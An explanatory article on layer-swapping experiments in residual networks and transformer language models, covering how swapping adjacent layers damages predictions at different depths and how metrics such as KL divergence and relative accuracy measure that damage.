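# Swapping adjacent transformer layers: how the damage varies with depth

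## What does it mean to swap two layers, and how is the damage measured?

Layer swapping is an experiment on a trained language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model processes text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. The experimenter swaps two neighbouring layers, changes nothing else, and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. Repeating this for every neighbouring pair gives a damage curve, which plots the damage from each swap against its depth in the stack. The curve helps show how much a layer's contribution depends on its position.

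### From text to prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most large language models are transformers, a design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain step by step in *Speech and Language Processing*.

The model first looks up each token in a table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of *d* numbers (512 in the original transformer, far more in large recent models), and is called the token's embedding. In the simplest designs, the model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

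The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token. Every layer takes the stream as input, computes an update of the same length *d*, and adds it to the stream. This account of the stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and Jurafsky and Martin also adopt it. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. No processing happens in the stream itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

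A layer, which many papers call a block, has two working parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens: it scores how relevant each of them is to the current one and adds up their contents, weighted by those scores. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, is a small network that works on each token separately. Ahead of each sublayer sits a normalisation step, which rescales the vector so that its numbers have a standard size. If *x* is the stream that enters a layer, the layer computes

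x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

and passes on

x′ + MLP(Norm(x′)).

In some models, such as the Pythia series from the research group EleutherAI, the two sublayers process the same input in parallel instead of running one after the other.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. Jurafsky and Martin note that the stream mostly represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token by the end. This change is one reason to expect that the order of the layers might matter.

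### The adjacent swap

If a model's five layers run in the order 1-2-3-4-5, swapping the third and fourth gives 1-2-4-3-5. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) define a swap at layer ℓ as running layer ℓ+1 before layer ℓ, each as a complete unit with its own attention, MLP and normalisation. The weights (the numbers the model learned in training) don't change, and both layers still run once.

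What changes is the input that each of the two layers gets. Let *x* be the stream as it leaves layer 2, and write F₃ and F₄ for the updates that layers 3 and 4 compute. In the normal order, the stream that reaches layer 5 is

x + F₃(x) + F₄(x + F₃(x)).

After the swap it is

x + F₄(x) + F₃(x + F₄(x)).

Layer 4 now runs without layer 3's update, which always preceded it in training, and layer 3 receives a stream that already contains layer 4's update. The sum after both layers differs from the original only to the extent that each layer's update depends on whether the other's is already present. Layers 1 and 2 are unaffected, so any error starts at the swapped pair, and the layers above can enlarge or shrink it. An early pair has most of the model above it, while the last pair has only the final normalisation and the unembedding.

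The model still runs after a swap because every layer takes in and returns a vector of length *d* for each token. The layers share a single architecture and differ only in their learned weights (Garcia, 2026, *No Free Swap*). The swapped model still outputs valid probabilities, though they may be useless. The experimenters do not retrain the model after the swap. Retraining would let the weights adapt to the new order, so the test would measure how well the model recovers rather than how much the original weights relied on the original order.

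A model with L layers has L−1 neighbouring pairs, and swapping each pair in turn gives L−1 points on the curve. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, ranges from 12 layers (11 pairs) to 48 layers (47 pairs). Qwen3-8B, which Garcia tested, has 36 layers and 35 pairs. Garcia counts layers from 0, so the first pair is 0 and 1. Lad and colleagues ran each altered model over one million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. A full set of swaps took them about eight hours per model on average, which is little computing time by the standards of the field.

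Two other interventions appear beside the adjacent swap in the literature:

- An adjacent swap runs both layers once, in reverse order.
- A replacement copies one layer's weights into another layer's place, so that one layer runs twice and the other not at all.
- A deletion skips a layer, so that the residual stream passes its place unchanged.

Lad and colleagues paired each swap with a matching deletion, running the layers in the order 1-2-4-3-5 and also as 1-2-4-5. In Garcia's paper, the formal "swap operation" is a replacement, what Lad and colleagues call a swap is an "interchange", and "swap-KL" refers to both. Replacement and interchange can give very different numbers for the same pair of layers, so readers need to check which one produced a given "swap distance".

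### Measuring the damage

To measure the damage from a swap, the experimenter runs the original and altered models on the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token at each position. Both models always receive the true preceding tokens (teacher forcing), so a bad prediction at one position does not affect the input for the next. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of measure that are easily confused. Capability metrics compare a model's output with the token that actually came next or the correct answer to a question, while distance metrics compare the altered model's output with the original's, whether or not the original was right.

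This example shows how much the measures can differ, with loss, entropy and KL divergence in nats. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and a swap changes their probabilities at one position as follows:

| | Original | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Top prediction | A | A |
| Loss if A is the true token | 0.357 | 0.511 |
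| Loss if B is the true token | 1.609 | 1.204 |
| Prediction entropy | 0.802 | 0.898 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.027 |

**Loss and perplexity.** The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, and the loss on a text is the average over positions. If A is the true token, the swap raises the loss from −ln 0.7 = 0.357 to −ln 0.6 = 0.511. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here 1.43 before the swap and 1.67 after. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even guess among ten tokens. Because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) advise comparing it only between models that use the same tokenizer. A swap doesn't change the tokenizer, so it is safe to compare perplexity before and after, but less safe to compare the raw rise across model families.

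The larger weakness is that increases and decreases in loss can cancel out. If B is the true token, the same swap *lowers* the loss by 0.405. Over a long text, the average may hardly change even though the model's output has changed at nearly every position. Dutta and colleagues saw something similar in quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to save memory. Each token's log-probability looked like the original model's with symmetric noise added, which leaves perplexity unchanged.

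**KL divergence.** This measure does not cancel, which is probably the best reason to prefer it for damage curves. With *p* for the original probabilities and *q* for the altered ones, it is the sum over all tokens of p · ln(p/q). In the example,

0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027.

The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. It equals the average rise in loss that the swap would cause if the next token were A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The result also depends on which model comes first. Putting the altered model first gives 0.029, and the difference between the two orders can be large when the swap changes the probabilities a lot. Garcia puts the original model first.

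KL divergence can be computed from text alone, without correct answers. For the same reason, it can't show whether a change improved the model. The divergence would be positive even if the altered model were better.

**Relative accuracy** is Lad and colleagues' name for the share of positions at which the altered model's top prediction matches the original model's. In the example, the top prediction is A both times, so the position counts as full agreement even though the confidence changed. Relative accuracy measures agreement with the original model rather than correctness, and the original is often wrong. If the original's top prediction is right at half of all positions and a swap leaves relative accuracy at 90%, the altered model could be right at anywhere from 40% to 60% of positions, depending on how many of the changed predictions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

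Relative accuracy can also exaggerate the damage. If probabilities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 become 0.44, 0.45 and 0.11, the top prediction changes even though the KL divergence is only about 0.0002. Near-ties like this are common enough to matter. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found exact ties for first place at between 0.15% and 6.21% of positions, depending on the model and text, merely because the models computed in 16-bit arithmetic. When relative accuracy is 99%, the missing 1% may therefore come from rounding as much as from damage.

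Felicio mainly studies how KL divergence converts into changed top predictions, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. For small disturbances, the share of changed predictions grows roughly as the square root of the divergence, because a disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, while KL divergence grows as ε². But the multiplier ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts, so an average divergence of 0.04 nats corresponds to anywhere from about 3% to about 11% of predictions changed. The disturbances included layer removal but not swaps, so these numbers may not hold for swaps. Whether or not they do, the same average can come from a few badly damaged tokens or many slightly damaged ones. KL divergence can reasonably be used to rank two pairs of layers in one model on one text, but equal values in two different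 models need not mean equal numbers of changed predictions.

**Prediction entropy** measures how widely a model spreads its probability. It is zero if one token gets all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. Entropy rises if a damaged model scatters its probability over much of the vocabulary, and falls if the model confidently predicts the same token whatever the text, which Lad and colleagues call mode collapse. KL divergence may be large in both cases, so entropy helps tell them apart. On its own, entropy is a poor gauge of damage because it doesn't depend on *which* tokens get the probability. Reversing the example to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 leaves the entropy unchanged, although the model now favours C and the KL divergence is 1.17 nats.

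**Benchmark accuracy** is the share of questions in a standard test that the model answers correctly. Lad and colleagues tested their swapped models on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage). Such scores come closest to what a user would notice, but they are coarse. When Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model one by one, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, barely changed at first, while the share of answers that switched between right and wrong rose almost linearly.

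It seems odd that nearly as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, since each question has more wrong options than right ones. The proposed explanation is that a model's wrong answers tend to have only a narrow lead over the runner-up, so a disturbance changes them more easily. In a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 13.2% of the wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones, and a fair number of the changed answers became correct. Compressed models with many changed answers also did markedly worse in open-ended conversation. In conversation, a model continues from its own earlier output, so one changed token alters the input for everything after it. Measurements under teacher forcing exclude this effect by design.

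## What did the first layer-swapping experiments find?

Researchers first rearranged the layers of trained networks in image recognition, a year before the transformer appeared. They used residual networks (ResNets), a 2015 design that made it practical to train image classifiers with a hundred or more layers. A ResNet is a stack of blocks, each containing a few convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick out local patterns. Each block adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. A skip connection carries the input around the block to the addition, and a transformer's residual stream runs along a chain of these connections.

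### Reordering image networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 110-layer ResNet, grouped into 54 blocks, to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. It misclassified 6.10% of the test images. They then deleted blocks one at a time, and most deletions made no noticeable difference. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting any one of the 15 layers reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

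For the reordering test, they picked *k* pairs of blocks at random, swapped the blocks in each pair and measured the error without retraining. The two blocks could be far apart, although *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) describes the test as a shuffling of adjacent blocks. The blocks in a pair had to match in size. A ResNet of this type has three runs of 18 blocks, and each run processes a coarser image with more filters than the run before, so a block from one run cannot work in another.

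Veit and colleagues measured the disorder with Kendall's τ, which compares the new order with the old one over every possible pair of blocks:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs now in reverse order) / (all pairs)

The error rose smoothly as τ fell from 1 to about 0.84. The 54 blocks form 1,431 pairs, so a single adjacent swap lowers τ only to 0.9986, while a τ of 0.84 means about 114 pairs have changed order. Most of the measurements therefore involve far more reordering than a single adjacent swap. They also pool swaps from different depths, so they don't show how the damage varies with depth.

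### Many short paths, or one estimate refined?

Veit and colleagues explained the result by counting paths through the network. After two blocks, the running sum is

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)).

If F₂ is linear, the last term splits into F₂(x) + F₂(F₁(x)). The output is then a sum over four paths: one that skips both blocks, one through only the first, one through only the second, and one through both in order. A network of *n* blocks has 2ⁿ such paths. Deleting a block removes half of them, while reordering blocks removes some and creates others that did not exist in training. Swapping two neighbouring blocks changes only the paths that pass through both, which are a quarter of the total.

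Most of these paths seem to matter very little. More than 95% of the paths in the 54-block network pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient, the signal training uses to adjust the weights, shrinks roughly exponentially with path length. Almost all of the gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch of images, which keeps every path short. Its error was 5.96%, not statistically different from the full network's 6.10%.

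If the network relies mainly on short paths, swapping two adjacent blocks should do little damage, because the swap reorders only the paths that pass through both. A path through *m* of the *n* blocks includes both with probability m(m−1)/(n(n−1)). For the 54-block network, that is 0.7% when *m* is 5 and 9.5% when *m* is 17. Deleting one block would break 9% of the 5-block paths and 31% of the 17-block paths.

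Veit and colleagues concluded that a ResNet is an ensemble, a large collection of shallow networks that jointly produce an answer, none of them essential. The peer reviewers at NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, liked the experiments better than the conclusion (NIPS reviews, 2016). One pointed out that the sum splits into 2ⁿ paths only if the blocks are linear, which they are not. Another thought the reordering test was too little evidence for calling the network an ensemble. A third offered a simpler explanation for the harmless deletions: each block's output is small compared with the sum of them all, so removing one changes little. That could explain harmless reordering too. Veit and colleagues gave the published version a more cautious title, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, and thanked the reviewers for suggesting it.

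Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) soon interpreted the same result differently in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They proposed that the first block in a run of equal-sized blocks roughly estimates a set of features, and later blocks refine that estimate. Because all of the blocks take in and produce versions of the same features, they should be interchangeable to some degree. In a 50-layer ResNet, the average gap between each block's estimate and the final value was close to zero in the first three of the four runs, and the spread of these gaps narrowed from block to block, as the theory predicts. Greff and colleagues acknowledged that a network could still come to depend on a particular order of refinements.

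Both explanations predict a mild, gradual loss, so the reordering test can't distinguish between them. The test also couldn't cover the boundaries where Greff and colleagues expected the features to change, because blocks on either side of a boundary differ in size and can't be swapped. Transformers don't have this restriction, since all their layers work on vectors of the same length.

Deletion experiments gave an early sign that depth matters. Jastrzębski and colleagues built a small ResNet with ten blocks of equal size, which makes it more like a transformer than the 110-layer network. Its first block changed the running sum by up to twice the sum's original magnitude. Removing the first few blocks was catastrophic, but removing most of the later ones had minimal effect. The 110-layer network showed no such drastic drops in performance, so the pattern depended on the architecture.

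### Swapping the layers of BERT

In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) applied adjacent layer swaps to BERT, a transformer language model that Google released in 2018. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* reported related findings for vision transformers the same year. A variant of BERT called ALBERT uses one set of weights for all its layers and performs about as well, and Zhao and colleagues wanted to know why that works. They reasoned that if BERT's layers already do similar things, it should be possible to exchange them.

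The first experiments used BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) on MNLI. In this task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would score about 33%. To save time, the researchers used a random subset of the data, with 39,271 examples for fine-tuning and 983 for testing. The unaltered model scored 80.14%.

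Swapping two adjacent layers lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average. Two of the eleven swaps (layers 1 and 2, and layers 6 and 7) raised it slightly. The test had only 983 examples, so 2 points is about 20 answers, and the standard error of a score near 80% is about 1.3 points. The small gains could easily be due to chance, and so could much of the variation between pairs. The average over all eleven pairs is therefore more reliable than the pattern across depth.

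Zhao and colleagues then tested all 66 possible swaps of two layers and averaged the results by distance. Accuracy generally fell as the layers got further apart, which fits the idea that neighbours resemble each other more than distant layers do. The trend reversed beyond a distance of 9. Accuracy was 62% after swapping layers 1 and 11, and 70% after swapping layers 1 and 12. Zhao and colleagues inferred that the first and last layers are very similar, perhaps because both are close to the model's input or output. They supported this with a separate measurement, which found that sublayers near both ends were generally easier to approximate with a linear function than those in the middle.

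This inference is weak because only three swaps span a distance of 10 or 11 layers, and both reported scores are still far below 80%. Two layers can also be about equally linear but compute quite different things.

Zhao and colleagues kept *k* of the 12 layers in place and shuffled the others at random, making 100 models for each value of *k*. Accuracy fell steadily as *k* decreased, but median accuracy dropped to chance only when three or fewer layers stayed in place. Even then, many individual models did well above chance, so some orders are evidently much less harmful than others, even when the same number of layers is moved.

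After three more passes through the fine-tuning data, most of the drop in performance from exchanging two layers disappeared. Some shuffled models with at least five layers in their original positions matched or beat the original 80.14%. The retraining took fewer than 2,000 weight updates, compared with over a million in BERT's original training. Zhao and colleagues took the quick recovery as further evidence that the layers are similar. But the models that beat the baseline were the best of many, and they had trained on the task for three more passes than the baseline. Retraining also lets the weights adapt to the new order.

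Another of their experiments counts against a strong reading of "similar". Imitating ALBERT, they built models that ran a single BERT layer 12 times. Without retraining, these models performed no better than chance. Fine-tuning improved them significantly, with the best results from layers 2 to 5, but models built from the higher layers still did badly. So although BERT kept working when most of its layers were swapped with a neighbour, no single layer could replace all the others. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the layers keep a certain hierarchy.

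They also suggested that BERT extracts simple features first whatever order its layers run in. The swap results fit that idea, but they are accuracy scores, which do not show which features the model had computed at each depth.

### The skip-connection control

To find out which part of the architecture makes the layers exchangeable, the natural experiment is to remove one component of BERT at a time and repeat the swaps. Zhao and colleagues tried this, but the altered models failed to train properly. They turned instead to small convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and trained three versions:

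- In the plain version, each layer's output replaced its input. An adjacent swap reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.
- A second version added layer normalisation, the rescaling step that BERT also uses. It was no more tolerant of swaps.
- A third version had a skip connection around every convolutional layer. Adjacent swaps caused almost no loss from a baseline of about 99%.

The difference comes from the layers' inputs. In a plain network, layer 4 receives only the output of layer 3. If layer 4 runs first, it receives the output of layer 2 instead, which may represent the image in a completely different way. With skip connections, the output of layer 2 is already part of the sum that layer 4 receives in the normal order, so a swap changes its input much less. The third version also held up far better than the others when Zhao and colleagues shuffled more than two layers.

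This is good evidence that skip connections can make a network's layers exchangeable and that layer normalisation alone does not. It is weaker evidence about BERT, because the digit networks have no attention and Zhao and colleagues left open what role attention plays. MNIST is also a very easy task, so some layers in the third version may have added almost nothing to the sum, and exchanging them would be harmless for that reason alone.

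The control also doesn't separate two possible effects of skip connections. They preserve most of a layer's usual input when the order changes, and they may lead training to produce layers that depend less on one another. The third version had skip connections in both training and the swap test, so its tolerance could come from either effect.

*Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) confirmed that a standard transformer does not train without skip connections, but found that transformers with modified attention can, though more slowly. Swapping the layers of such a model could test the role of skip connections in a transformer more directly.

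### What BERT leaves open

BERT differs from the models behind today's chatbots in ways that matter for a damage curve. It is an encoder, so each token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it, and it does not generate text from left to right. It also normalises the running vector after each addition, so its residual stream is not the plain sum found in most newer models.

The task also makes much of the damage hard to detect. A fine-tuned BERT picks one of three answers for each pair of sentences, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so an error is much more likely to show. BERT also has only 11 pairs of adjacent layers, too few to tell a gradual change with depth from a sharp one.

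Swapping layers 1 and 2 left BERT's accuracy intact, but Lad and colleagues found that swapping the first layer in GPT-2 and Pythia models was catastrophic, so it is risky to generalise from BERT.

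## How much does a swap cost at each depth of a GPT-style model?

In GPT-style models, which predict text from left to right, swapping the first two layers ruins the predictions, while swapping two adjacent layers in the middle does little harm. In some models the damage rises again at the last pair. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark first published their swap experiments on these models at a workshop in 2024, and *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee et al., 2025) extended the study to 16 models in five families.

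### The models and the text

| Family and developer | Parameters | Layers | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B | 12, 24, 36, 48 | 11, 23, 35, 47 |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 24, 24, 32, 32 | 23, 23, 31, 31 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 1.3B, 1.3B, 2.7B | 24, 24, 32 | 23, 23, 31 |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 1B, 3B | 16, 28 | 15, 27 |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 24, 28, 36 | 23, 27, 35 |

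The 16 models have 428 pairs of neighbouring layers in total. The main damage curves, which plot KL divergence, relative accuracy and the change in entropy, cover the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, which have 224 of these pairs. The benchmark score curves cover all 16.

Lad and colleagues drew their million tokens of test text at random from the Pile because it resembles the models' training data. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which also includes a collection of web pages much like GPT-2's training text. The match is less certain for the other three families, whose developers have not released their training data.

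With a million tokens, chance variation is very small. If a swapped model agrees with the original at 90% of positions, the standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, assuming the positions are independent. They are not quite independent, so the true error is somewhat larger, but still far below the 1.3 points in the BERT experiment. Small differences between neighbouring points on these curves are therefore probably real, at least for this kind of text.

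Before the tests, the researchers simplified the weights in a way that leaves the predictions unchanged. The normalisation step in GPT-2 and Pythia standardises the vector, multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset b. A weight matrix W with its own offset c comes straight afterwards, so the two operations merge into one. With x̂ for the standardised vector and diag(γ) for the matrix that applies the scale,

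W(diag(γ)x̂ + b) + c = (W diag(γ))x̂ + (Wb + c).

The learned part of the normalisation thus becomes part of the layer's own weights and moves with the layer in a swap.

### A deletion to match each swap

Lad and colleagues matched each swap with a deletion from the swapped order. For example, removing layer 3 from 1-2-4-3-5 gives 1-2-4-5. If *x* is again the stream that leaves layer 2, layer 5 then receives *x* + F₄(*x*).

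Layer 4 receives the same input, *x*, in both altered models, so it computes the same update in both. The only difference is whether layer 3 still runs, one place late. Subtracting each altered stream from the normal one gives the two errors:

swap: [F₃(x) − F₃(x + F₄(x))] + [F₄(x + F₃(x)) − F₄(x)]

deletion: F₃(x) + [F₄(x + F₃(x)) − F₄(x)]

The second bracket, the change in layer 4's update when layer 3 has not yet run, appears for both the deletion and the swap. Deleting layer 3 also loses its whole update, while swapping the two layers loses only the difference between layer 3's usual update and the one it computes after layer 4.

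Suppose, as a made-up example with single numbers in place of vectors, that layers 3 and 4 normally add 1 each, for a total of 2. After a swap, layer 4 runs first and adds 0.95 without layer 3's update, then layer 3 adds 0.9, for a total of 1.85. Deleting layer 3 instead leaves only layer 4's 0.95. The swap is therefore off by 0.15 and the deletion by 1.05.

Some researchers prefer to replace a deleted layer's update with its average over many texts, which disturbs later layers less. Lad and colleagues left the update out, to stay consistent with the swap order. They deleted each layer in turn, so a model with L layers has L deletions but only L−1 swaps. The last swap corresponds to deleting the next-to-last layer, so deleting the final layer has no matching swap.

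### The first pair

Swapping layers 1 and 2 or deleting layer 1 was catastrophic in the GPT-2 and Pythia models. The damaged models produced very high-entropy predictions instead of collapsing onto a single token.

For scale, GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have an entropy of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. If the original model's entropy at some position is 3 nats, the KL divergence from the original to that uniform distribution is 10.8 − 3 = 7.8 nats, which is the damage from losing all information about the text. A model that is confident about a wrong token can diverge even more.

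For the first pair of layers in the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, Garcia reports the damage from replacement rather than from a swap. Replacement in the worse direction gave a KL divergence of 2.60 nats, averaged over 100 short prompts. On text that followed the original model's own probabilities, that would multiply perplexity by 13.5, the exponential of 2.60. Swaps did no more damage than replacements in any pair that Garcia tested, so 2.60 nats is an upper limit for the swap on those prompts, not an estimate of it.

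Deleting layer 1 helps locate the problem because, like the swap, it makes layer 2 run directly on the embeddings, an input layer 2 never received in training. The swapped model then runs layer 1, but on a stream that already contains layer 2's unusual update. Both models fail, so running layer 1 one place late does not repair the damage.

Lad and colleagues explain the result by treating the first layer as an extension of the embedding. This is clearest in Pythia, where the sublayers run in parallel. The first MLP therefore receives only the current token's embedding, and its output for a given token is the same in every text. One could compute these outputs in advance for the whole vocabulary and add them to the embedding table. On this view, the later layers were trained on the extended embeddings and are not suited to the original ones.

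In 2024, Lad and colleagues correctly claimed that the output of Pythia's first MLP depends only on the current token. In the 2025 revision, they extended the claim to the whole first layer, which goes too far because every first layer includes an attention sublayer that brings in earlier tokens. In GPT-2, the first MLP runs after attention, so even its input contains some context.

They also suggested in 2024 that deleting the first layer leaves the rest of the network without access to the immediate context. That is hard to reconcile with the embedding account, in which the first layer's output depends only on the current token, so deleting it removes no context. Every later layer also has its own attention sublayer. Their other suggestion, that later layers receive inputs unlike any they met in training, is more convincing. But they inferred the first layer's role largely from the damage,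 so the damage isn't independent evidence for that role. If the embedding account is right for Pythia, deleting only the first MLP should do most of the harm, and deleting only the first attention sublayer should do much less.

### The middle pairs

The damage drops sharply after the first pair of layers. Lad and colleagues describe the middle layers as remarkably robust to deletion and small changes of order. Garcia's measurements give a rough idea of the amount of damage, but they come from fewer and shorter texts and mostly from other models.

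Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and therefore 31 neighbouring pairs. Replacement raised the loss by less than 0.05 nats in 27 of them, and the median over all pairs was about 0.014. Swapping raised the loss less than replacement did in every pair, so at least 27 of the swaps raised it by less than 0.05 nats, and at least half raised it by no more than about 0.014, equivalent to a rise of about 1.4% in perplexity. The least damaging swap, of layers 25 and 26 (counting from 0), raised the loss by 0.001 nats. In Pythia-1.4B, which Lad and colleagues also tested, the least damaging swap was of layers 19 and 20, at 0.023 nats. Both pairs are more than three-quarters of the way up the stack, so the least damaging swap need not be near the middle.

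For the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, Garcia reports replacement costs below 0.10 nats for all neighbouring pairs except the first, which would put the other 22 swaps below 0.10 as well. But Garcia states that every pair involving the last layer costs more than 2.0 nats. The two statements contradict each other for the last neighbouring pair, so the 0.10 limit is safe only for the 21 pairs between the first and the last.

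It is less clear where the sensitive region at the start ends. In 2024, Lad and colleagues singled out the first layer, but in the abstract of the 2025 version they write more broadly that "early and final layers" cause the most degradation. Garcia's deletions in Llama-3.1-8B fit the broader wording. Removing layer 2 raised perplexity by 24.1% and removing layer 3 by 20.2%, compared with 9.2% for layer 11 or layer 25. Layer 2 is the third layer in the stack, so the damage from a deletion seems to decline over several layers. The decline need not be smooth. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6 raised perplexity by 73.9%, while removing layer 17 raised it by only 2.5%. These are all deletions, and a model that can't work without a layer may still tolerate having it moved one place.

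Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token. Garcia's least damaging replacement in GPT-2, between layers 4 and 5, did 0.036 nats of damage on average, but the highest value was 0.25, about seven times as much. Even where the average damage is low, a few passages may be damaged much more.

### Why a swap does less harm than a deletion

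For middle layers, the swap produced a lower KL divergence than the matching deletion in all eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, so running a layer one place late was evidently better than skipping it. Earlier experiments on vision transformers showed the same pattern.

Garcia's results suggest that removing a layer can do much more damage than swapping it with a neighbor. Removing layer 25 from Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity by 9.2%, while the divergence from swapping it with layer 26 is equivalent to a rise of about 0.1%. In Pythia-1.4B, removing one layer from the region where swaps did the least damage raised perplexity by 9.8%, compared with the equivalent of 2.3% for the least damaging swap. The deletion figures are rises in perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the swap figures are converted from KL divergence on separate prompts, so only the rough size of each gap is informative.

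Lad and colleagues took the comparison as evidence that some of the model's operations are commutative, meaning that they give the same result in either order, but added that this needs further experiments. Their caution is justified, because a swap can do less damage than a deletion even when the order of the layers matters. In the made-up case above, if layer 3 added only 0.3 when it ran late, instead of its usual 1, the swap would be off by 0.75. That is still less than the deletion's 1.05, although the order would clearly matter a great deal. Better evidence for commutativity is that most middle swaps do little damage in absolute terms. Lad and colleagues also compared the layers' updates using cosine similarity and found that a moved layer's output stays close to its usual one.

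### The last pair

In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers did about as much damage as swapping the first two, and both swaps produced high-entropy predictions. GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions after the last two layers were swapped. The damage therefore peaks at the first layers in all the models, but rises again at the last layers in only some of them.

No later layer can correct an error at the end of the stack, but this is true of both GPT-2 and Pythia, so it can't fully explain why Pythia fails.

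Lad and colleagues speculate that order matters at the two ends of the model because the layers there change the residual stream the most. In the early layers, the attention output is large compared with the MLP output. The MLP output grows with depth and peaks in the final layers in all 16 models. But those 16 include the GPT-2 models, where swapping the last two layers does little damage, so a large update alone does not make a layer sensitive to its position. The update's direction must also matter, and so must how much the update depends on the previous layer.

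### What the figure of 72–95% covers

The best-known result of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* is that models retain 72–95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy without retraining. Top-1 accuracy counts only the token to which a model gives the highest probability. The range appears in the abstract, and Lad and colleagues don't specify which interventions, depths or models it includes. They reported the same range in the 2024 abstract, when they had tested fewer models.

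The range pools swaps with deletions. Deletions do more harm in the middle of the stack, so the low end probably reflects deletions more than swaps, and a typical middle swap may well preserve more than 72% of the model's accuracy. The range also can't describe the first pair, or the last pair in Pythia, because a swap that scatters the model's probability over the vocabulary would not preserve that much accuracy.

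Lad and colleagues may have left out the edges and given the lowest and highest values for the rest, or they may have averaged over depth, which would hide the worst swaps. If swapping the first pair preserved nothing and every other swap preserved 95%, the average would be 86% in a 12-layer model with 11 pairs and 93% in a 48-layer model with 47 pairs. In the 2024 abstract, Lad and colleagues also wrote that models with more layers are more robust. If they based this on averages over depth, part of the trend would arise because one bad pair lowers the average less in a deeper model.

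"Retaining 72% of accuracy" is also ambiguous about what was measured. It could mean a relative accuracy of 72%, the measure in the main curves, or that the number of correct predictions fell to 72% of the original number. If the original model is right at half of all positions, the first reading allows a score anywhere from 22% to 78%, while the second gives exactly 36%.

A rough check suggests that the upper end of the range is compatible with Garcia's measurements, if the range refers to agreement. Under the square-root rule that Felicio found for small disturbances, 95% agreement corresponds to a divergence of between 0.008 and 0.15 nats, depending on the model and text. Most of the middle swaps in Llama-3.1-8B cause a divergence within or below that band. Felicio did not test swaps, so this shows only that the numbers are plausible. The damage curves are a much better source than the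 headline for the damage a swap causes at a particular depth.

### Benchmark scores

Lad and colleagues report the same general pattern on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA as for KL divergence. Scores collapsed after interventions on the first layer and generally on the last, but held up well after those in between. Their appendix has two sets of these curves, both captioned "after layer swap". The accompanying text covers layer interventions in general, so one set may show deletions.

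The three tests differ in how clearly they can show damage. HellaSwag offers four endings for each passage, and most ARC-Easy questions have four options, so a model that is guessing still scores about 25%. The smallest GPT-2 scores only around 30% on HellaSwag with its layers in the normal order, so its score can fall only about 5 points, and a flat curve is weak evidence of robustness. A model also only has to rank the right option above three others, and a swap can change many next-token probabilities without changing that ranking.

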